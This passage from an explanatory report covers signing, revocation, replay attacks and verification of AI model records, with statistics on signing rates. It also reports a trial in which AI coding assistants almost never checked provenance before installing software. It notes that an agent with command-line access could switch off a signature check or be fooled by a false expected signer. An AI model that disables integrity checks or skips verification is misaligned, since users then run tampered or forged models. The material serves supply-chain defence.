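A developer testing its own model has even more freedom. Tarn could practise in private until it knew that Plover would do well, and only then log its plan. It could also log five plans and link only to the one that worked out. Customers can discover the other four plans by reading all of Tarn's log entries, but private practice leaves no entry. The best protection against it is an outside auditor with questions that Tarn has never seen.

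### Expiry and revocation

A true record can become false without anyone altering it. Trillian describes the truth of a claim as a degree of confidence that can change sharply when new evidence arrives. In Plover's case, the new evidence came in May, when some of the benchmark's questions were found in its training data.

An expiry date limits how long an old record can do harm. Plover's card expires on 30 June, so a customer who checks the date will reject it in August. But the card still passes that check between the withdrawal in May and the end of June. A shorter period would require Tarn to sign new cards more often, and customers would reject a good model whenever Tarn forgot to do so.

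A *revocation list* covers the time before expiry. It is a signed, dated list of the certificates or records that their issuer has withdrawn. The customer's software has to download the latest copy and check it for Plover's card. An attacker who controls the customer's connection can block the download, and many programs then carry on without it, because otherwise any server failure would stop people working. The attacker can also supply last month's list, which has a valid signature but doesn't mention the withdrawal, so the lists need their own expiry dates. Even without an attacker, revocation takes time to reach every machine. After the Fina case, Cloudflare advised companies to check their own devices instead of assuming that the revocations had taken effect.

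Revoking a key causes more disruption than revoking one record, because all the genuine records signed with that key become invalid too. OpenAI delayed revoking its Mac certificate for this reason. A trusted timestamp allows a narrower withdrawal. If Tarn learns that a thief took its key on 3 March, customers can keep accepting signatures that an independent service time-stamped before that date and reject the rest. The service must be independent because a thief with the key can write any date inside the record. The browser makers' cut-off date for Entrust similarly spared websites with older certificates.

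Sigstore's short-lived certificates mostly remove the need to revoke keys, but they don't keep the signed record up to date. The log entry keeps a keyless signature acceptable after its certificate expires, so the customer's software would still accept the one on Plover's card in August, two months after the card's own expiry date, unless the software also checked that date.

### Replaying an old record

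An attacker can replay an old model along with its old record. Suppose Tarn releases Plover 2 to repair a dangerous flaw in Plover 1's chat template. A compromised host could keep serving Plover 1 with its original signed manifest. The signature, the signer's name and every digest would be correct. The customer's software would detect the replay only if it already had information about Plover 2.

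A customer can guard against replay of a chip's report or a live answer by sending a fresh random number to be included in it. This doesn't work for a model card, because Tarn signs the card once, before the customer chooses a number.

Software repositories therefore use a different method, The Update Framework. Besides signing each release, the publisher regularly signs a small statement of which version is current, and this statement expires, often within a day or a week. A host that keeps serving the old statement will fail the check once it expires. Customers' software also records the newest version listed so far and rejects older ones. The method requires the publisher to keep a signing key online constantly, and customers can't install anything new if the publisher goes out of business. It also relies on the publisher to withdraw a bad version, and a developer whose sales depend on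 81.2 may be slow to do so.

### Old signature algorithms

Signatures can also become unreliable as their algorithms become easier to break. NIST retired 1024-bit RSA signatures, for example, because their security margin had become too small. Once an algorithm is broken, a forger can sign a new record and backdate it, so even genuine signatures made with that algorithm stop being good evidence.

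Records that must be kept for a long time may outlast the security of their signatures. If Harrow signs Sift's declaration in December 2027, it must keep the declaration until December 2037, but NIST proposed in 2024 to disallow today's common signature algorithms after 2035. Harrow can preserve the evidence by getting a new timestamp with a stronger algorithm while the old signature is still secure. The timestamp shows that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it. A timestamp made after the old algorithm fails doesn't help, because the record could already be a forgery.

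### "It's on a blockchain, so you can trust it"

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists among the industry's misconceptions some vendors' argument that recording a model's provenance on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single operator can quietly change an entry. The survey's funders include blockchain companies.

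Their main objection is that a provenance record doesn't prove provenance. If Tarn enters a false list of training data, the blockchain will preserve the false list. Customers still couldn't work out from a true list how Plover behaves, because its behavior also depends on how Tarn trained it. Even customers who have the weights have no generally effective way to find a backdoor. Similarly, a ledger entry stating that Plover gave a certain answer to a certain question doesn't show that Plover ran at all.

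ReplayAudit's exact replays of fine-tuning show that an auditor can sometimes check a model's weights against its training process. Allen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that random variation in most training makes this infeasible, even in principle. ReplayAudit's evidence came from replaying the training, and recording the digests on a blockchain would not have supplied it.

A blockchain can preserve a record of what somebody claimed and when. In Allen and colleagues' example, an organisation publishes digests of its open models so that users can check that their copies are unmodified. A transparency log does the same job at lower cost, but the computers maintaining a blockchain have to agree on one version, which makes it harder to show different entries to different people. That protection is weaker for users who read the ledger through a single company's website, as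 many do. Storing data on a blockchain is also expensive, so existing platforms often keep the training data elsewhere, where users can't access it. A customer may then find a permanent digest of a dataset on the ledger but be unable to see what the dataset contains.

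## How often records are signed and checked

Suppose Tarn signs Plover's manifest and card, logs both signatures and withdraws bad scores promptly. These steps make a customer safer only if someone, or their software, compares the record with the files and the expected signer, and refuses the model if the comparison fails.

People use "signed" and "verified" loosely for four different situations:

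1. Tarn publishes a signature beside the model.
2. A website displays the signature, perhaps as a badge, and the reader relies on the website.
3. The customer's software checks that the signature is valid for these files.
4. The customer's software also checks that the signature came from tarn-labs, the name the customer expected.

Verification catches an impostor who signs with their own key only if it compares the signer's name with the expected name. Most statistics, however, count signatures whether or not anyone checked them.

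### How many publishers sign

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed AI models for 2026. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts on NGC, and Kaggle has tried signing uploads automatically. Hugging Face is far larger, but the last good measurement of signing there covers 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) reports that measurement, based on packages and models with at least five versions.

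| Registry | Contents | Signed in 2023 | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, users signed individual commits (saved sets of changes), so one model could mix signed and unsigned changes. Of about 2 million commits, 1,240 were signed, and 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys and its engineers declined to share them. Outsiders could only see whether the site marked a signature as valid. The later OMS format lets a customer check a model without Hugging Face's help.

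Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. That requirement is the obvious explanation for the gap between 97 percent and 1 percent, though the study wasn't a controlled experiment and Java developers may differ from other developers in ways that affect signing. PyPI's rate fell after the site stopped encouraging signatures in 2018. News of attacks had no visible effect on signing rates, even on Docker Hub after attackers broke into it in 2019. Where signing was optional, publishers who had signed one version of a package were roughly 40 times as likely as average to sign a later one.

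Maven requires signatures, but more than a quarter of them failed verification, nearly always because the public key had expired, was missing or was otherwise bad. Few Java developers would have noticed, since Maven's standard build tool doesn't check these signatures without a plug-in.

For software source code, *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, an archive of public software projects. The July count didn't test whether the signatures were valid, and most of them were made by GitHub, which automatically signs commits made on its website, rather than by the developers themselves. Of 62.6 million authors, about half had only platform-signed commits, and 0.74 percent had signed with a key of their own. Personal signatures are also often hard to check. Mockus looked up 398 personal keys on a public key server and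 found only 78.

*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) examined 869,437 commits from 60 popular projects, using GitHub's own verdict on each signature. It found that 33.27 percent were correctly signed. When commits made by bots or through GitHub's website were excluded, the share fell to 9.65 percent of the remaining 399,520. It was 28.35 percent for security projects and 2.55 percent for machine-learning projects such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. The machine-learning figure covers the code of AI tools. People who publish model weights may behave differently, though there's no obvious reason to expect them to be more careful.

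GitHub's display of signatures doesn't help much either, because the badges appear on a page of commits that users rarely open. An unsigned commit normally gets no badge, so a reader has to notice that it's missing. GitHub marks an unsigned commit "Unverified" only if the supposed author has turned on an optional setting.

A customer could in principle check a quantised model without the converter's signature by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* tested whether publishers record enough information to do this. Among the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, 198 had suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed, and all of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

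The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. Using only the details in the model cards, they reproduced one exactly. After filling in the missing details, they reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors. A determined verifier could therefore often succeed by trial and error, but few customers will go to that trouble for a free model.

### How many users check

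Data on checking is much scarcer. The best large-scale figure comes from Docker, whose images package a program with everything it needs to run. Since 2015, Docker Content Trust had let users check a publisher's signature before downloading an image, but they had to switch it on. When Docker (2025) announced the feature's retirement, fewer than 0.05 percent of downloads from Docker Hub used it. The signature service shuts down completely on 8 December 2026.

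Indifference isn't the only explanation for the low use of signature checking. Users who turned it on could download only signed images, and publishers had signed about 1 percent of images in 2023. The usage figure also leaves out people who had moved to newer signing tools. Even so, usage was very low for a check that took one setting to enable.

### The coding-assistant trial

AI assistants now often install software, and they could check every record in seconds. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether they do. Shan deposited the full protocol on 22 August 2026, eight days before the first trial, which left less room to adjust the measures to suit the results.

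A random draw with fixed screening rules picked six research projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing. Shan made nine copies of each. One was unmodified, and the others contained records an assistant could look at, or contradictions in the project's own information. In each trial, an assistant received one copy in an isolated container, with instructions to install it. Shan scored the container's logs of opened files and commands and ignored the assistant's own account.

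The main measure was whether the assistant opened a record before deciding to install or refuse. The totals for the 1,920 main trials were:

| Copy of the project | Trials | Opened a record in time |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 384 | 0 |
| Bill of materials | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release, wrong signer | 192 | 1 |
| Build attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Build attestation, wrong signer | 192 | 0 |
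| Statement of the project's official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four kinds of record, all valid | 192 | 0 |
| Contradictory project information | 192 | 1 |

That makes nine trials, or 0.5 percent. In three of the nine, the assistant never installed anything because it ran out of turns or produced unreadable output. No assistant ran a verification command in any trial.

The copies with the wrong signer imitated a forged or hijacked release by carrying a signature from an identity other than the one the project declared. No assistant checked a signature, so the trial doesn't show whether an assistant that did would refuse these copies.

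Shan ran half the trials with a program that asked for approval before each command and half with one that didn't. Assistants opened a record in three of the 960 trials with approval and six of the 960 without. A script approved every request, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a person sometimes refused.

All nine cases came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5. Shan also ran a smaller test on three more capable models, using only the unmodified copies and the copies with all four kinds of record.

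| Model | Trials | Cost per trial | Opened a record in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, on a local computer | 1,200 | No usage fee | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | $0.014 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | $0.103 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | $0.048 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | $0.068 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | $1.001 | 0 |

Sonnet's trials cost $37.02 in total, or $4.11 for each trial in which it opened a record. Fable completed only 50 of its 72 planned trials because the study reached its $100 spending limit. It refused to install the software in six of those 50 trials, but it had not read any of the records.

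Shan concludes that paying more did not lead to verification. That is true of these trials, but they can't show that Fable is less careful than Sonnet. Even if Fable opened records at Sonnet's rate of 2.5 percent of trials, it would have a 28 percent chance of opening none in 50. On the same two kinds of copy, Sonnet also opened none in 108 trials.

The design has other limits, most of which Shan acknowledges:

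- The containers had no network connection, so an assistant couldn't consult a public transparency log.
- Shan had installed only basic build tools, so an assistant might have had no program for checking signatures. A failed attempt would presumably have appeared in the command log, however, and there were no attempts.
- Most installation commands failed because the container couldn't fetch other packages the software needed.
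- The assistant received a local copy and a request to install it. It might reasonably have assumed that the user already trusted the copy, which is less natural when it picks a package from a public registry.
- Each program used one fixed prompt, and nobody asked the assistants to check anything.
- Every case in the main trials came from two of the six projects.

The trial had too few cases to rank the models or the kinds of record. It gives good evidence that assistants rarely checked under these conditions, but no evidence about assistants that were told to check or given a tool for checking.

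AI agents also write the automated jobs that release and install software, where a signature check could run every time. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) searched a public collection of agents' code changes that ends in 2025. Of 9,659 changes to release or testing automation, 23 mentioned a program that verifies signatures. Seven of the 23 added a check and none removed one. An agent making a small edit often has no reason to mention verification, so these counts don't show how many of the projects verify signatures elsewhere. But they suggest that agents seldom add checks on their own initiative.

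### Who should run the check

Shan argues that the program running the assistant should do the checking, because neither the model nor the approval step did. The same argument applies to people, who missed many false addresses in the QR-code experiments even when looking for them. The alternative is to leave checking to whoever uses the model. According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025), signing lets consumers and their software validate a file without relying on an intermediary's reputation. Customers lose that independence if they leave the check to a hub.

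The choice changes the trust root, and with it what an attacker has to do.

| Who checks | What the customer has to trust | How an attacker gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The user or their agent | The expected signer's name or key, and the checking program | Relies on nobody checking, or supplies a false name to expect |
| The installer or model loader | The maker of that program, and whoever writes its list of accepted signers | Gets onto the list, or persuades the user to switch off the check |
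| The hub | The hub's operator, its login system and its checking software | Breaks into the hub, or changes the files after download |

Enforcing signature checks in the loader looks like the best default. The checks run where the files are, so they can catch changes that a hub's check at upload would miss, and nobody has to remember to run them. An organisation can also write its own list of accepted signers rather than trust the hub to judge who is genuine.

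The main difficulty is that if most models are still unsigned, a loader that requires signatures would reject almost all of them. Maven's experience suggests that a hub could get more models signed by requiring signatures. Sigstore also proposes building automatic signing into machine-learning software as well as hubs, so that saving a model would also sign it.

Someone still has to decide which signers to trust. A loader that accepted any valid signature would accept one from Mir2k, and even requiring an exact match with the right project and release job would not have stopped the TanStack malware. A company with ten model suppliers can list them, but a loader with millions of users would need a list from someone else. Whoever supplied that list would have power over model publishers similar to the power browser makers have over certification authorities.

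The list also has to be kept where an agent can't change it. An agent that takes the expected signer's name from the model's own page can be fooled in the same way as a person, and an agent with command-line access may be able to turn the check off.

The time it takes to hash a large model is a weaker objection, because it is a reason to make checks faster, not to leave them to users. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes hashing on the graphics processor and arranging the digests in a Merkle tree so that the software needs to recheck only the affected parts after a small change.

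Enforced checks also have to be reliable. In August 2025, certificates for signatures on Docker's official images began to expire. Downloads started failing, but only for users who had turned on Docker Content Trust. Docker's workaround was to turn off the signature check. For the newer signing tools, Docker now recommends software that refuses to deploy unsigned images, so the check no longer depends on each user's settings.
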